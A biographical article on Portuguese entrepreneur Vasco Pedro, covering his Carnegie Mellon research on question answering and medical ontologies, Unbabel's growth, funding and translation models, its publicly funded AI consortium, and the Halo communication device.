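# Vasco Pedro: a career from Carnegie Mellon to Unbabel and Spinnable

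## Education, research at Carnegie Mellon and first companies

Vasco Calais Pedro is a Portuguese language technologist and entrepreneur. He earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, had two start-ups fail, and in 2013 co-founded Unbabel, a translation company in Lisbon. He led Unbabel until TransPerfect, another translation company, bought it in August 2025. Unbabel's Portuguese subsidiary went into insolvency in March 2026. As of December 2026, Pedro runs Spinnable, which sells small businesses AI agents, which are language models with the tools, memory and permission to carry out tasks on their own.

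Unbabel built its business on combining machine translation, in which software translates text from one language to another, with post-editing, in which a person corrects the software's output. Pedro's main research papers, though, concern question answering and ontologies. In computing, an ontology is a structured list of the concepts in a field and the relations between them that software can read. A medical ontology might contain the concepts "fever" and "influenza" and record that fever is a symptom of influenza.

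### Degrees and dates

According to a profile in the Lisbon news site A Mensagem, Pedro studied language and knowledge engineering at the University of Lisbon, then won a Fulbright grant for study in the United States and went to Carnegie Mellon. The profile is by Jonathan Littman, an organiser of public demonstrations of Pedro's later work. In an interview for *Unbabel* (2020), a page from the European Investment Fund, Pedro described his subject as artificial intelligence with a minor in linguistics, which may just be a plainer description of the same degree.

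Pedro's master's and doctorate, both in language technologies, are usually dated to 2003 and 2009. The Official Board's *Vasco Pedro*, an entry in a commercial directory, gives these dates, but it isn't a strong source on its own because it still listed Pedro as Unbabel's chief executive in March 2026, seven months after the sale. There is better evidence for the doctorate in *Curriculum Vita*, by Pedro's supervisor, Jaime Carbonell, who directed Carnegie Mellon's Language Technologies Institute. Its list of Carbonell's completed doctoral students, drawn up around 2014, includes Pedro but gives no years or thesis titles.

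Other documents are consistent with Pedro finishing in 2009. He was still publishing from the institute in 2007, and a patent application from July 2008 places him in Pittsburgh. A Mensagem's statement that a planned two-year stay grew to six years fits less well, because Pedro was already a co-author on a Carnegie Mellon project in 2002. However, the two degrees are exactly six years apart, so the figure may cover only the doctorate.

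Vasco Pedro's profile on The Org also lists internships at Google and Siemens Medical Solutions. The Siemens work led to a paper and a patent application. The profile gives no date or project for his time at Google.

### JAVELIN: choosing among ways to answer a question

The 2002 project was JAVELIN, a system for answering questions in ordinary English from a large collection of documents. Its builders entered it in the question-answering contest at the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), an annual evaluation run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2003 the contest's main task consisted of factoid, list and definition questions, according to NIST's *Proceedings* (2003).

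The fullest description of JAVELIN is *The JAVELIN Question-Answering System at TREC 2003*, by Nyberg, Mitamura and colleagues (2003). Different questions seemed to need different methods, so the team built several and added a planner to choose among them. The planner estimates how useful the result of each possible next step would be, takes the most promising step, checks the result and plans again if necessary.

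One of the paper's own examples is "What country is Aswan High Dam located in?"

1. The question analyzer works out the type of answer wanted, here a location, and picks out keywords likely to stand near the answer.
2. The retrieval module looks for documents. It starts strictly, with all the keywords within three words of each other, then loosens the requirement to windows of 20, 100 and 250 words, and then to the whole document. It can also drop less important keywords along the way.
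3. The planner picks an extractor, a module that pulls candidate answers out of those documents. JAVELIN had four: one matched hand-made patterns, one measured how close a candidate stood to the question's words, and two were classifiers trained on old questions. For locations the planner tries the pattern matcher first.
4. On this question the pattern matcher found nothing. The planner switched to one of the classifiers, a support vector machine, which did return candidates.
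5. The answer generator ranked the candidates, with Egypt first and Saudi Arabia second, and the planner ran a last check that the confidence was above zero.

The answer generator also filtered candidate answers by type, using WordNet (a large dictionary of English that records relations between words), a gazetteer of place names and the web. If the question was which continent Egypt is on, the candidates might be "Middle East", "Arab", "Islam" and "Africa", and the generator should keep only "Africa", the only continent among them.

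In the 2003 contest JAVELIN came out a little above the median system on definitions and below it on everything else.

| Question type | Best system | Median system | JAVELIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factoid (share correct) | 0.700 | 0.177 | 0.133 |
| Definition (F score) | 0.555 | 0.192 | 0.216 |
| List (F score) | 0.396 | 0.069 | 0.052 |

The F score combines how much of a system's answer is right with how much of the right answer it found. JAVELIN answered 55 factoid questions correctly and did best on locations, with 20 of 64 correct. The analyzer assigned the wrong answer type to about a third of the list questions.

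Nyberg and colleagues tested their central idea, the planner, against a fixed sequence that always used the support vector machine. On 500 questions from the previous year's contest, the planner got 79 right and the fixed sequence got 77. The planner chose extractors by answer type alone, and the team calculated that even a perfect ordering by answer type would have reached only 85, while picking the best sequence for each question would have reached 120. Better choices could therefore have helped a lot, but answer type was too weak a signal to choose by. The team also blamed tuning the planner on the same questions it had used to develop the extractors, which probably made the extractors look better than they were.

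Type checking had a larger effect, raising scores by about 12% on one older set of questions and by about 23% on location questions, where the gazetteer helped.

Neither the planner nor the contest scores can be attributed to Pedro personally. The 2003 paper has 16 authors and doesn't specify their individual contributions. Its author list is alphabetical after the first five names, so Pedro's position doesn't indicate how large a role he had. The paper traces the planning algorithm to earlier work by Laurie Hiyakumoto and Manuela Veloso, and the parser to Eric Nyberg and Teruko Mitamura. Other papers indicate that Pedro was a member of the team over several years. He is one of 13 authors of *The JAVELIN Question-Answering System at TREC 2002* (Nyberg, Mitamura and colleagues, 2002) and one of 11 of *JAVELIN I and II Systems at TREC 2005* (Nyberg, Frederking and colleagues, 2005).

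### Federated ontology search

Pedro is listed first on the ontology work. Carbonell lists a 2006 paper, "Federated Ontology Search", by Pedro, Nyberg and Carbonell. *Federated Ontology Search for the Medical Domain* (Pedro, Lita and colleagues, 2007) followed with a medical version, with three co-authors at Siemens Medical Solutions and Carbonell as fifth author. Lucian Lita, one of the three at Siemens, had been Carbonell's student and a co-author on JAVELIN. The Siemens patent application, *System and Method for Creating and Searching Medical Ontologies* (Pedro, Lita and colleagues, 2009), describes the method in the most detail.

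The problem had already come up on a small scale in JAVELIN, which consulted WordNet, a gazetteer and the web to check one answer. It was much larger in medicine, which had many overlapping ontologies written in incompatible formats. The obvious fix, merging them all into one, is expensive according to the patent application. Somebody has to work out which concepts correspond across ontologies, and sometimes there is no one-to-one match. The mapping needs constant repair because the ontologies keep changing, and the experts qualified to build medical ontologies are costly.

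The main example of this approach is the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), from the US National Library of Medicine, which combines roughly 100 medical dictionaries. According to the application, it had taken 15 years and many thousands of hours of work, and held over a million concepts. But it mostly recorded relations such as "symptom of" between classes of concepts rather than individual concepts, so a user couldn't use it to find out which medicines treat a particular disease.

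Federated search leaves the ontologies as they are and merges only their answers. A program sends the same query to several ontologies, such as a request for everything similar to a concept or connected to it by a given relation. Each ontology runs the query in its own way and returns a small graph, with concepts as points and relations as the lines between them. The program then looks for matching links across the graphs and joins graphs that overlap enough.

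Here is an illustration, with invented contents and numbers. Suppose a program asks two ontologies which diseases have fever as a symptom. Ontology A returns influenza and malaria. Ontology B returns influenza and pneumonia. The link between fever and influenza is in both, so the software treats it as one link and raises its confidence by the rule

$$C = 1 - \prod_i (1 - C_i)$$

where each $C_i$ is the confidence that one ontology attaches to the link. With 0.8 in A and 0.6 in B, the result is $1 - 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.92$. Malaria and pneumonia join the merged graph with their confidence unchanged. Nobody has had to match what A and B contain about kidneys or broken bones, and if B's editors rewrite their kidney entries next week, there is no mapping to repair.

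The same step separates different meanings of a word. In the application's example, a program queries three ontologies for concepts similar to "bank". Two return river banks and one returns a financial bank. The software should merge the two river results and keep the financial one separate.

One drawback is that inexact graph matching is computationally hard (NP-complete), and the system has to do it for every query, although a quick screening step discards pairs that are clearly too different. Another is that the system compares names by spelling, counting the short runs of letters they share. This handles typing errors and word endings well, but it would do badly with "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", which mean the same thing but share almost no runs of letters, unless the ontologies supply the synonyms. The system also needs a figure for how far to trust each source. The application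 gives UMLS 0.9, Wikipedia 0.5 and WordNet 0.4, and suggests expert judgement as one way to set such values.

Pedro and colleagues describe a prototype that searched UMLS, WordNet and Okinet, an ontology that Siemens was building automatically from Wikipedia. The accuracy figures in the application are for building an ontology, not for searching several. The building method treats every link between two Wikipedia articles as a possible relation, labels some of them from section headings (such as a link to "fever" under "Symptoms" in the article on flu), and spreads those labels to neighbouring links. In a test on 4,308 medical concepts and 7,465 relations, the team hid some of the labels and had the software recover them. Average precision (the share of assigned labels that were right) and recall (the share of labels recovered) ranged between 70% and 90%, depending on how many labels the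 software started with.

Those are decent numbers for an automatic method, but the test links were ones that the simple heading rules had already labelled, with a manual check afterwards, so links without such clues may well be harder. The abstract of the 2007 paper attributes low maintenance cost and high reusability to the search method but gives no figure. As of 2024, Springer listed one later work citing the paper. At this point, the case for federated search rested much more on the argument about cost, which seems to me sound as far as it goes, than on measured results.

 

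Researchers around Pedro were working on translation in these years. Carbonell had founded Carnegie Mellon's Center for Machine Translation in 1986, and his publications include a 2006 paper with Ariadna Font-Llitjós on automating post-editing and several from 2010 onward with Vamshi Ambati and Stephan Vogel on translation by online crowds. Both subjects are close to what Unbabel later sold. Pedro is not an author of those papers, so any influence would have come from working nearby.

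### Bueda and Dezine

Pedro returned to Lisbon in 2009 and "promptly failed in his first two startups", as A Mensagem puts it. A Mensagem doesn't name them, but they are presumably Bueda and Dezine.com, the two companies that both The Org and The Official Board list before Unbabel.

Pedro co-founded Bueda and was its chief executive. The company sold semantic advertising, which generally means matching adverts to what a page is about and not just to the words on it. The business suited his background, as he had spent years on software for relating concepts. He also co-founded Dezine.com, where he led the technical team. The Org doesn't describe Dezine.com's product.

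Neither profile gives the companies' dates or locations, or the reasons they closed. The "Inc." in Bueda's name suggests it was an American company, so it is unclear how much of it was ever in Lisbon. Carbonell still listed Pedro as "CEO of Bueda Inc." around 2014, but the entry was probably out of date, since Unbabel was already running by then.

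## Building Unbabel, 2013 to 2024

In spring 2013, according to A Mensagem, Pedro took some colleagues on a surfing trip to Aljezur, on Portugal's south-west coast, and gave them a notebook for business ideas. The ideas converged on removing language barriers, and five of the group founded Unbabel: Pedro, João Graça, Sofia Pessanha, Bruno Silva and Hugo Silva. Pedro became chief executive and Graça chief technology officer.

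Pedro and Graça already knew each other from research. According to Notion Capital, a later investor, Pedro was a research assistant professor at Instituto Superior Técnico, Lisbon's engineering school, where Graça earned a doctorate. These ties to the school probably explain why its *Unbabel raises $ 23 million in new funding round* calls Unbabel a spin-off of the school and names only those two as founders.

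The team built a rough prototype and applied to Y Combinator, a Californian accelerator that makes small investments in large groups of start-ups and coaches them for a few months. A Lisbon venture firm offered them €300,000 on the day Y Combinator invited them to an interview, and they flew to San Francisco. Pedro recalled ten years later that the panel, which included Garry Tan and Sam Altman, asked so many questions that the founders couldn't show their demo. As they were about to leave, Graça held up a laptop with the prototype running, and Tan phoned that day to accept them. The five shared a one-bedroom flat during the winter 2014 programme.

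Unbabel had raised $1.5 million by July 2014. In Y Combinator's *Unbabel (YC W14) Raises $1.5M To Expand Translation Service, Grow Customer Base* (2014), Pedro reported about 160 paying customers four months after launch, with sales growing about 15% a week. That compounds to roughly 75% over four weeks ($1.15^4 \approx 1.75$). Over a full year it would multiply sales about 1,400 times, so the rate reflects a very small company's first months. The number of editors grew more slowly, at 12% a week, so sales per editor were rising.

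### What happened to a message

Unbabel came to specialise in customer service. In the EIF interview, Pedro argued that companies had previously needed to hire native speakers for each language, which was expensive and meant choosing staff more for their languages than their expertise. With Unbabel, one agent who spoke one language could serve customers in 30.

Suppose a hotel guest in China writes in Chinese to complain that the hotel charged her card twice, and the support agent reads only English.

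1. Software translates the complaint into English, and the agent reads it in the hotel's usual support system.
2. The agent writes a reply in English, and the software translates it into Chinese.
3. A quality-estimation model predicts how good the Chinese is. It has only the English reply and the Chinese output to go on, since nobody has written a correct translation to compare them with.
4. If the score is high enough, the reply goes straight to the guest. If not, a human editor corrects it first, and software checks the result.
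5. The correction becomes training data.

In 2018 the editors were a pool of 55,000 people whom Unbabel had vetted but who weren't necessarily qualified translators, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. *Tower+* (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) describes one way that Unbabel's researchers later used corrections, which was to pair the machine's version with the editor's and train a model to prefer the editor's.

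Step 4 accounts for almost all of the translation cost. Suppose the machine costs 1 cent a message and an editor costs 50 cents (these prices are invented). If 60% of messages go to an editor, the average cost is $1 + 0.6 \times 50 = 31$ cents. If 20% do, it is 11 cents. Better machine translation lowers that share, but only if the quality-estimation model can recognise the better output. If the model is overcautious, the company pays editors to read messages that were already fine, and if it is overconfident, the guest gets a bad reply. Editing also takes time, which matters more in live chat than in email.

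This is presumably why Pedro kept returning to quality estimation. In *Unbabel Acquires EVS Translations*, an article in the language-industry trade publication Slator, he called it the industry's "most underused tool" because it lets a customer choose between different machine systems and human translators.

By September 2019 Unbabel was translating over a million customer-service messages a month, more than five times its 2018 volume, according to Unbabel (2019). In the same announcement, the company said customers had reported cost savings of "up to 76%", but this is a best case, and it gave no breakdown of what those customers had been paying before.

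### Funding and valuation

The published rounds are fairly consistent.

| Date | Round | Amount | Some of the investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Seed | $120,000 | Y Combinator |
| July 2014 | Seed | $1.5 million | |
| May 2015 | Seed | $1.5 million | Caixa Capital, Workday Ventures |
| October 2016 | Series A | $5 million | Notion Capital, Faber Ventures |
| January 2018 | Series B | $23 million | Scale Venture Partners, Microsoft, Salesforce, Samsung |
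| September 2019 | Series C | $60 million | Point72 Ventures, Greycroft, Indico |
| December 2023 | Late stage | $21 million | Iberis Capital, GED Ventures Portugal |

Adding a $50,000 item that Wellfound's *Unbabel Funding Rounds, Valuation & Investors* also lists, the rounds up to 2019 come to $91.2 million. This is the $91 million that Unbabel announced with its Series C. The 2023 round brings the total to $112 million, the figure in A Mensagem. The two totals are therefore both right, for different dates. (There is a small disagreement over the Series A, which EU-Startups (2018) puts at $5 million and the company database Dealroom at $4.5 million, but both versions round to $112 million.)

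The third total comes from Pedro's 2025 speaker biography for the conference HumanX, which credits him with raising "over $135 million". That is at least $23 million more than the known rounds combined. The difference could be loans or public grants, or somebody may have counted the Series B twice, since that round was almost exactly the same size. Without a breakdown of the larger total, $112 million is the better figure for money from investors.

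A Mensagem also called Unbabel Portugal's eighth "unicorn", a private company worth more than $1 billion, after the December 2023 round. This looks like a mistake. Dealroom gives a valuation of $300 million at that round, and ECO News' *Unbabel investor challenges sale of start-up to TransPerfect* (2026) reports around €300 million going into 2025. ECO may have been repeating the valuation from the round, but both figures are less than a third of what a unicorn needs. Unbabel didn't disclose its valuation in 2019, so an earlier peak above $1 billion can't be ruled out, but A Mensagem tied the claim to the 2023 round.

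### Buying translation agencies

From 2021 Unbabel also grew by buying other companies. The first was Lingo24, a British translation agency, whose purchase closed on 16 December 2021. Pedro wouldn't disclose the price but told Slator that the deal would help Unbabel "expand beyond customer service faster", starting with marketing. The purchase increased Unbabel's staff from 205 to more than 330, according to ECO News' *Unbabel acquires language translation company Lingo24* (2021). Pedro presented the deal as part of "language operations", his term for running all of a company's translation centrally instead of department by department.

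In January 2023 Unbabel announced the purchase of EVS Translations, a German agency with nearly 150 employees that specialised in legal and financial work. Pedro told Slator, which had advised Unbabel on the purchase, that Unbabel wanted access to the German market and more data for training translation systems in fields where it had little. In June 2023 Unbabel announced that it had also bought Bablic, an Israeli company whose software translates websites (Unbabel, 2023). Unbabel borrowed to buy both companies, and the loan later contributed to Unbabel's own sale.

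The purchases made Unbabel look more like a conventional translation agency, with more staff and more human work to manage. That could pay off if its software made the acquired agencies cheaper to run. Pedro said Lingo24's customers were already getting faster turnaround, but he planned to run EVS as a separate business at first, so any savings there would have come later. Unbabel still wasn't profitable at the end of 2023. Pedro said in CMU Portugal's *Portuguese platform Unbabel secures $21 million in funding* that the company was focused on profitability and that the new funding was a step in its acquisition strategy.

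### COMET and quality estimation

The 2019 funding round was also meant to expand a research lab in Pittsburgh, and Unbabel's best-known research appeared the next year. In *COMET*, Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) set out to replace the standard ways of scoring machine translation. Older metrics such as BLEU count the short word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference translation. If the reference reads "We have refunded the second payment" and the software produces "Your money for the duplicate charge is on its way back", BLEU gives a very low score because the two share almost no words, though either would satisfy a hotel guest who had been charged twice.

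COMET compares meanings instead. It takes three texts: the source, the machine's output and the reference. A language model already trained on many languages, XLM-RoBERTa, turns each into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Call these $s$, $h$ and $r$. COMET then builds one long list

$$x = [h;\ r;\ h \odot s;\ h \odot r;\ |h-s|;\ |h-r|]$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors number by number and the bars give the size of each difference. If $h$ were (0.9, 0.2) and $r$ were (0.8, 0.2), for example, $|h-r|$ would be (0.1, 0), a sign that the output and the reference are close in meaning. A small neural network turns $x$ into a score. During training, it adjusts itself until its scores come as near as possible to those that people gave the same translations.

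The team trained two models this way, each on a different kind of human judgement. One predicted how much editing a translation needed. The other was trained on 12,000 translated customer-support chat messages from Unbabel's own business, in which annotators had marked errors and weighted them 1 for minor, 5 for major and 10 for critical. A third model, with a different design, was trained on pairs of translations to predict which one people preferred.

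Rei and colleagues then tested how often each metric preferred the same translation as people did when comparing two. On English to German, BLEU agreed with people about 62% of the time and the best COMET model about 71%. The paper reports these as correlations of 0.248 and 0.427. The model trained on support chats had very little training data and reached 70% on a public test set. For translations from English into eight languages, at least one of the three COMET models beat the older metrics in each language, but no single model did so in all eight.

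A customer-service message has no reference translation, so Unbabel needed a version that worked without one. COMETKiwi predicts quality from the source and the output alone. This is harder, because the model has to infer what a correct translation would be, but it can run on live messages. Unbabel also used it to filter training data.

Such scores are useful but imperfect. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) tested a larger COMETKiwi model on three texts. A human translation scored 0.55, a text that was half correct and half untranslated scored 0.38, and the untranslated source text scored 0.23. The model ranked the three correctly, but the untranslated text still got over 40% of the human translation's score.

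Pedro raised the money, set Unbabel's direction and sold a product that depended on the research described below, but he didn't co-write the COMET paper or the Tower papers. Ricardo Rei is first author on two of them. André Martins, Unbabel's head of AI research, is the senior academic on the Tower work, which Unbabel's team did with university researchers in Lisbon and elsewhere. Pedro's doctorate would have helped him judge the research, but it isn't evidence that he designed it.

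### TowerLLM and the claim to beat GPT-4o

After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, Unbabel faced competition from general-purpose language models that could translate well without specialised training. Its researchers tried adding that training to an existing model. *Tower* (2024), by Duarte Alves and colleagues, started from Meta's LLaMA 2. They trained it further on text in ten languages, including texts paired with their translations, and then on instructions for translation tasks such as correcting errors. The resulting model beat other open models and was "competitive" with GPT-4. According to *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026), the paired texts helped most when translating out of English.

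Unbabel announced a commercial version, TowerLLM, on 6 June 2024, and claimed that it translated better than OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google and DeepL. In its press release, Unbabel (2024) described the model as "made from scratch to be multilingual". This is misleading if it means that Unbabel trained the whole model itself, because Graça (2024) wrote in a company blog post that day that Unbabel had built on large public models and that the opportunity lay in customising them.

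The tests covered 14 language pairs, plus financial, legal, medical and technical texts translated from English to German. Unbabel used its customers' data and scored the results with COMET-22, a later COMET model. TowerLLM's average lead over the other systems was 0.4 to 1.4 points across the language pairs and 1.8 to 2.6 points on the specialist texts. By Graça's conversion, people would agree 73% of the time that the higher-scoring model was better if the gap was 0.4 points, and 96% of the time if it was 2.6 points. The smallest lead was therefore far from decisive evidence that TowerLLM was better, though the largest was fairly convincing if the metric was fair to both models.

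The test may have favoured TowerLLM, because Unbabel had trained it partly on its own translation data and selected that data with COMETKiwi, a close relative of the metric that judged the result. A model trained on text that one COMET model scores highly will tend to produce text that another scores highly, whether or not people agree with the scores. Unbabel also overstated its results in at least one language. Unbabel's *Introducing TowerLLM, Multilingual by design* claims wins in six languages including German, but Kahn (2024), in *Unbabel says its new AI model has dethroned OpenAI’s GPT-4*, reported that GPT-4 and GPT-4o were slightly better from English to German. TowerLLM's largest lead was about 1.5%, in Korean.

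A better test came later that year at WMT, the field's main annual translation competition. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) compared the entries with eight large language models and four online services in 11 language pairs, using professionals to judge the translations. The preliminary ranking had relied on two automatic metrics, one of them COMETKiwi, so the human judgements mattered especially for Unbabel. According to the Tower+ paper by Rei and colleagues, Unbabel's entry, Tower v2, ranked first in 8 of the 11 pairs. This is good evidence that Unbabel's approach was among the best in the world in 2024. It doesn't directly confirm the June claim, because Tower v2 had 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), while the TowerLLM models announced in June had 7 and 13 billion.

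### After 2024

Tower v2's lead was short-lived. When Unbabel's researchers released Tower+ in June 2025, their own comparison showed Tower v2 behind GPT-4o on translation and far behind it on everything else.

| Model | Translation, 7 major languages | Translation, 24 language pairs | General chat (win rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.69 | 85.21 | 61% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86.41 | 85.19 | 67% |
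| Tower v2 (70B) | 86.40 | 83.74 | 4% |
| Tower+ (9B) | 86.25 | 84.38 | 33% |
| Tower+ (72B) | 86.68 | 83.74 | 55% |

The translation scores come from a different COMET model, and the win rate is against a fixed baseline, Qwen 2.5 72B. The GPT-4o version is from November 2024, newer than the one TowerLLM was compared with in June.

The last column matters for translation too, because business customers want a system that follows instructions, such as using their glossary or writing dates in the local format. On an English-to-Chinese test of this, Tower v2 scored 3.14 out of 6 and GPT-4o scored 5.81. Tower+ was meant to fix the problem and mostly did. Its 72-billion-parameter version scored 5.55 and matched GPT-4o on the seven major languages. But matching GPT-4o is a much weaker selling point than beating it, particularly when customers may already be paying for it.

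Human judges at WMT in 2025 found a larger gap. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 of 16 language pairs. From English to Italian, one of the languages in Unbabel's 2024 claim, Gemini scored 79.4 out of 100, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 79.0 and the 9-billion-parameter Tower+ 61.2. In Korean, TowerLLM's best language in 2024, Tower+ had an error penalty of 7.2, more than twice GPT-4.1's 3.3. Tower+ did better in Icelandic, where it scored 57.4 to Claude 4's 47.8, though Gemini scored 77.6.

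The comparison was uneven because the 9-billion-parameter Tower+ is small, and Kocmi and colleagues ran it with generic prompts instead of the ones it was trained on, which may have lowered its scores. But the larger version scored even lower in Icelandic, at 46.3, so size alone doesn't explain the gap. Google and OpenAI have since replaced the models in these tests with stronger ones.

Rei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They expected specialised training to add less as general models became better at languages, and didn't know whether it would help the very largest models at all. They could still argue on efficiency grounds that, for a well-defined job like translation, a business may be better off with a small specialised model than a very large general one. Unbabel had made a similar argument about price when it launched TowerLLM. The argument is reasonable, but it depends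 on general models staying expensive.

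## Publicly funded AI projects in Portugal and Europe

Public grants paid for part of Unbabel's research. The largest, worth €14.8 million, came from Portugal's Recovery and Resilience Plan (PRR), the country's programme for spending EU pandemic-recovery money. Unbabel had earlier led a much smaller project called MAIA, and its researchers also helped build EuroLLM, a family of open language models. Pedro was chief executive when Unbabel took on this work, but other people mostly designed and ran it. His clearest personal contribution was the idea for Halo, a communication device for people who can't speak.

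### MAIA

MAIA (Multilingual AI Agent Assistant) ran from April 2020 to April 2023. The "agent" in the name is a human customer-service agent, whom the software was meant to help. Unbabel led the project under CMU Portugal, a partnership programme between Carnegie Mellon and Portuguese institutions. Unbabel's partners were Carnegie Mellon and two Lisbon research centres, INESC-ID and Instituto de Telecomunicações. Unbabel's funding notice, *MAIA* (2021), lists eligible costs of €1.72 million, of which an EU regional fund covered €789,520.

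The main technical problem was that translation systems handled a chat one sentence at a time. Unbabel's project page, *MAIA*, gives the example of an English-speaking agent who writes "your boss" to a Portuguese customer. Portuguese has different forms for a male and a female boss. The customer's first message shows that the boss is a woman, but a system that processes only the current sentence can't use that information to choose the right form.

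In *Project MAIA* (2020), Graça, Dimas and colleagues planned to compress the conversation so far into a small memory for the translation model to consult. They also planned to suggest replies to the agent, track the customer's mood, and build two demonstrators for the travel and tourism industries. Pedro isn't one of the paper's five authors.

The project's most visible result is a collection of real bilingual customer-service chats. A 2020 research contest on chat translation used data made from artificial English dialogues. The 2022 contest replaced these with part of the MAIA collection, covering English paired with German, French and Brazilian Portuguese (Farinha, Farajian and colleagues, *Findings of the WMT 2022 Shared Task on Chat Translation*, 2022). In 2024, the organisers added Dutch and Korean and chose test conversations in which context mattered most (*Findings of the WMT 2024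 Shared Task on Chat Translation*, 2024). This gave other researchers a way to measure the "your boss" problem. It is less clear whether the tourism demonstrators became products.

### How Unbabel came to lead the Center for Responsible AI

The PRR grant was almost 19 times MAIA's EU funding. It came through the PRR's "mobilising agendas", under which companies and research centres apply together for money to develop new products. IAPMEI, the Portuguese agency for competitiveness and innovation, coordinates these agendas.

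According to A Mensagem, the application grew out of Halo. Around 2021, Paulo Dimas, Unbabel's vice-president of innovation, pressed Pedro to put more resources into the device. They met a Portuguese minister, who liked it and encouraged them to think of it as part of something bigger. Dimas then thought of including it in a consortium, which became the Center for Responsible AI.

Unbabel (2022) announced the Center that November with 25 members: eleven start-ups, eight research centres, a law firm and five large organisations that would try out the products. The start-ups included Feedzai, which detects payment fraud, and Sword Health, which provides digital physical therapy. The large organisations included the pharmaceutical company BIAL, the retailer Sonae and a hospital in Porto.

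Taxpayers were to provide about two-thirds of the Center's €78 million, which Unbabel's announcement described as an investment by the consortium, and the members had to provide the rest. Mais Transparência, the Portuguese government's transparency portal, lists €51.49 million in PRR grants and no loans.

In this project, "responsible AI" meant fairness (reducing bias against particular groups), explainability (making it possible to see why a system gave its answer) and sustainability (using less energy). *The Center for Responsible AI Project* (Henriques, Farinha and colleagues, 2024) gives Unbabel's "Translation for High Risk Content" as an example of a product. If a leaflet warns patients not to take a medicine with alcohol and the translation drops the "not", a single quality score for the whole leaflet might still be high. A tool that marks the missing word would be much more useful,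 and the Center's publications include work by Unbabel researchers on detecting individual errors in this way.

To develop each product, a start-up worked with research centres and a prospective user in what the consortium called a "product pod". The start-up brought a practical problem, the researchers worked on the difficult parts of it, and the user tested the result.

Dimas ran this work. He spoke for the consortium at its launch and became the Center's chief executive. Pedro also had real responsibility, since he backed Halo and headed Unbabel, which led the consortium and received the most money. But the 2024 project paper doesn't list him as an author, and Unbabel's launch announcement doesn't quote him.

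### What the money produced

Unbabel Lda, the Portuguese subsidiary, had received €13.29 million of the €14.83 million it was due, or 89.6%, according to Mais Transparência data from August 2026. ECO News' *Sword Health proposed to take over leadership of Unbabel’s AI consortium* (2025) gave a higher figure, €14.13 million, based on the same portal's data from August 2025. That was 37% of everything the consortium's members had received by then, and more than twice Sword Health's €6.57 million.

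A running total of payments shouldn't fall by €840,000. The drop could reflect a correction, or money that Unbabel returned or IAPMEI reassigned, but neither the portal nor ECO gives a reason. The later figure is the better measure of the net amount Unbabel has received.

Progress was slow at first. Henriques and colleagues reported that the members had invested €19 million by mid-2024, almost three years after the official start date of October 2021. The end date later moved from December 2025 to June 2026. According to Essential Business' *Investment agency probes Unbabel over €13.3 million funding*, the consortium had finished only two of its 21 projects by August 2025, and all four of Unbabel's were still under way.

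The Center became an independent non-profit organisation in May 2025, with Dimas still in charge. The grant-funded consortium remained separate and needed a new leader after TransPerfect bought Unbabel that August. The Center asked IAPMEI to approve a change, and ECO reported that Sword Health was the proposed replacement. A project sheet from INESC-ID (2026) lists Sword Health as leader.

Dimas gave a much more positive account in July 2026, in an interview for *Portugal* (2026), a report by the Portuguese news agency Lusa. The table compares the latest reported results with the original plans. Most of the targets come from an official project sheet that the law firm Vieira de Almeida published.

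| | Planned | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 21 | 18, plus an energy-rating tool (July 2026) |
| Patents | 20 | 25 (July 2026) |
| Skilled jobs | about 215 | 163 (June 2024) |
| Master's degrees and doctorates | about 130 | 40 in progress (June 2024) |
| Sales | over €217 million in exports | €39 million in turnover forecast for 2027 |

The two figures may not measure the same thing. IAPMEI counted two completed projects, while Dimas counted 18 products with direct applications, and an unfinished project could already have produced a usable product. It is also possible that the consortium went from two finished projects to 18 products in under a year, as many projects probably had the same deadline. Dimas also had an interest in presenting the consortium as a success. The patents are weak evidence about Unbabel, because Dimas credited Sword Health as their main source.

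The investment figures are the most certain part of this account. Dimas said that members had invested €66 million by the end of March 2026, over €20 million of it from private sources. Whether Unbabel completed its own four projects matters more for Pedro's record. IAPMEI was still examining this after the insolvency, and the grant might have to be repaid.

### Halo

In 2016, during a boring meeting, Pedro wondered whether he could answer messages without speaking or typing. He proposed the idea to Dimas, who led the project with interns and part-time help. They first tried electroencephalography (EEG), which measures the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, but the signals were too noisy to control anything reliably. They switched to electromyography (EMG), which measures electrical activity in muscles. A laboratory at the University of Coimbra made the sensor sleeve.

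At a demonstration in San Francisco in May 2023, Pedro, blindfolded, slightly contracted a muscle in his arm to choose among replies generated by a language model. The audience had typed a question about his favourite Portuguese food, and a few seconds later an eleven-word answer about grilled sardines with roasted potatoes appeared on the screen.

The model could offer a plausible answer because it had information about Pedro. The team calls this personalised model an "AI persona". *Augmenting Human Communication with AI* (Farinha, 2025) describes a later version. The user and their family answer questions about the user's life, preferences and relationships, and the software stores the answers in a searchable database along with past conversations. When someone asks the user a question, the software finds the relevant entries and passes them to the language model, which uses them to write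 possible replies. The user hears these through headphones and selects one.

This design makes Halo fast, but it also restricts what a user can say. The sardine answer is about 80 characters long, so selecting it letter by letter would take about 80 selections, while Pedro needed one. However, choosing one of $n$ replies conveys only $\log_2 n$ bits. If there were four replies, for example, the choice would convey 2 bits, and the model would supply the rest of the sentence. If Pedro had wanted to say that he had stopped liking sardines in the past week, he could have done so only if the model had offered that reply.

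SlashGear's *This New AI Technology Could Give You Almost Telepathic Communication Abilities* reported Unbabel's claim of 20 words a minute for Halo, against about two for Stephen Hawking's system. But Halo's model generates most of the words, so its speed is not directly comparable with that of a person composing their own sentences.

Halo required the user to move a muscle and didn't read thoughts or brain activity, so a person with no voluntary muscle control couldn't use it. TechCrunch's headline in 2023 nevertheless asked whether this was communication "using thought alone". Pedro also added to the confusion by telling The VC Corner that the device translated "bioelectrical signals from your brain". A command to move a muscle does start in the brain, but Halo detected it only at the muscle, and the command conveyed a choice between replies, not their content.

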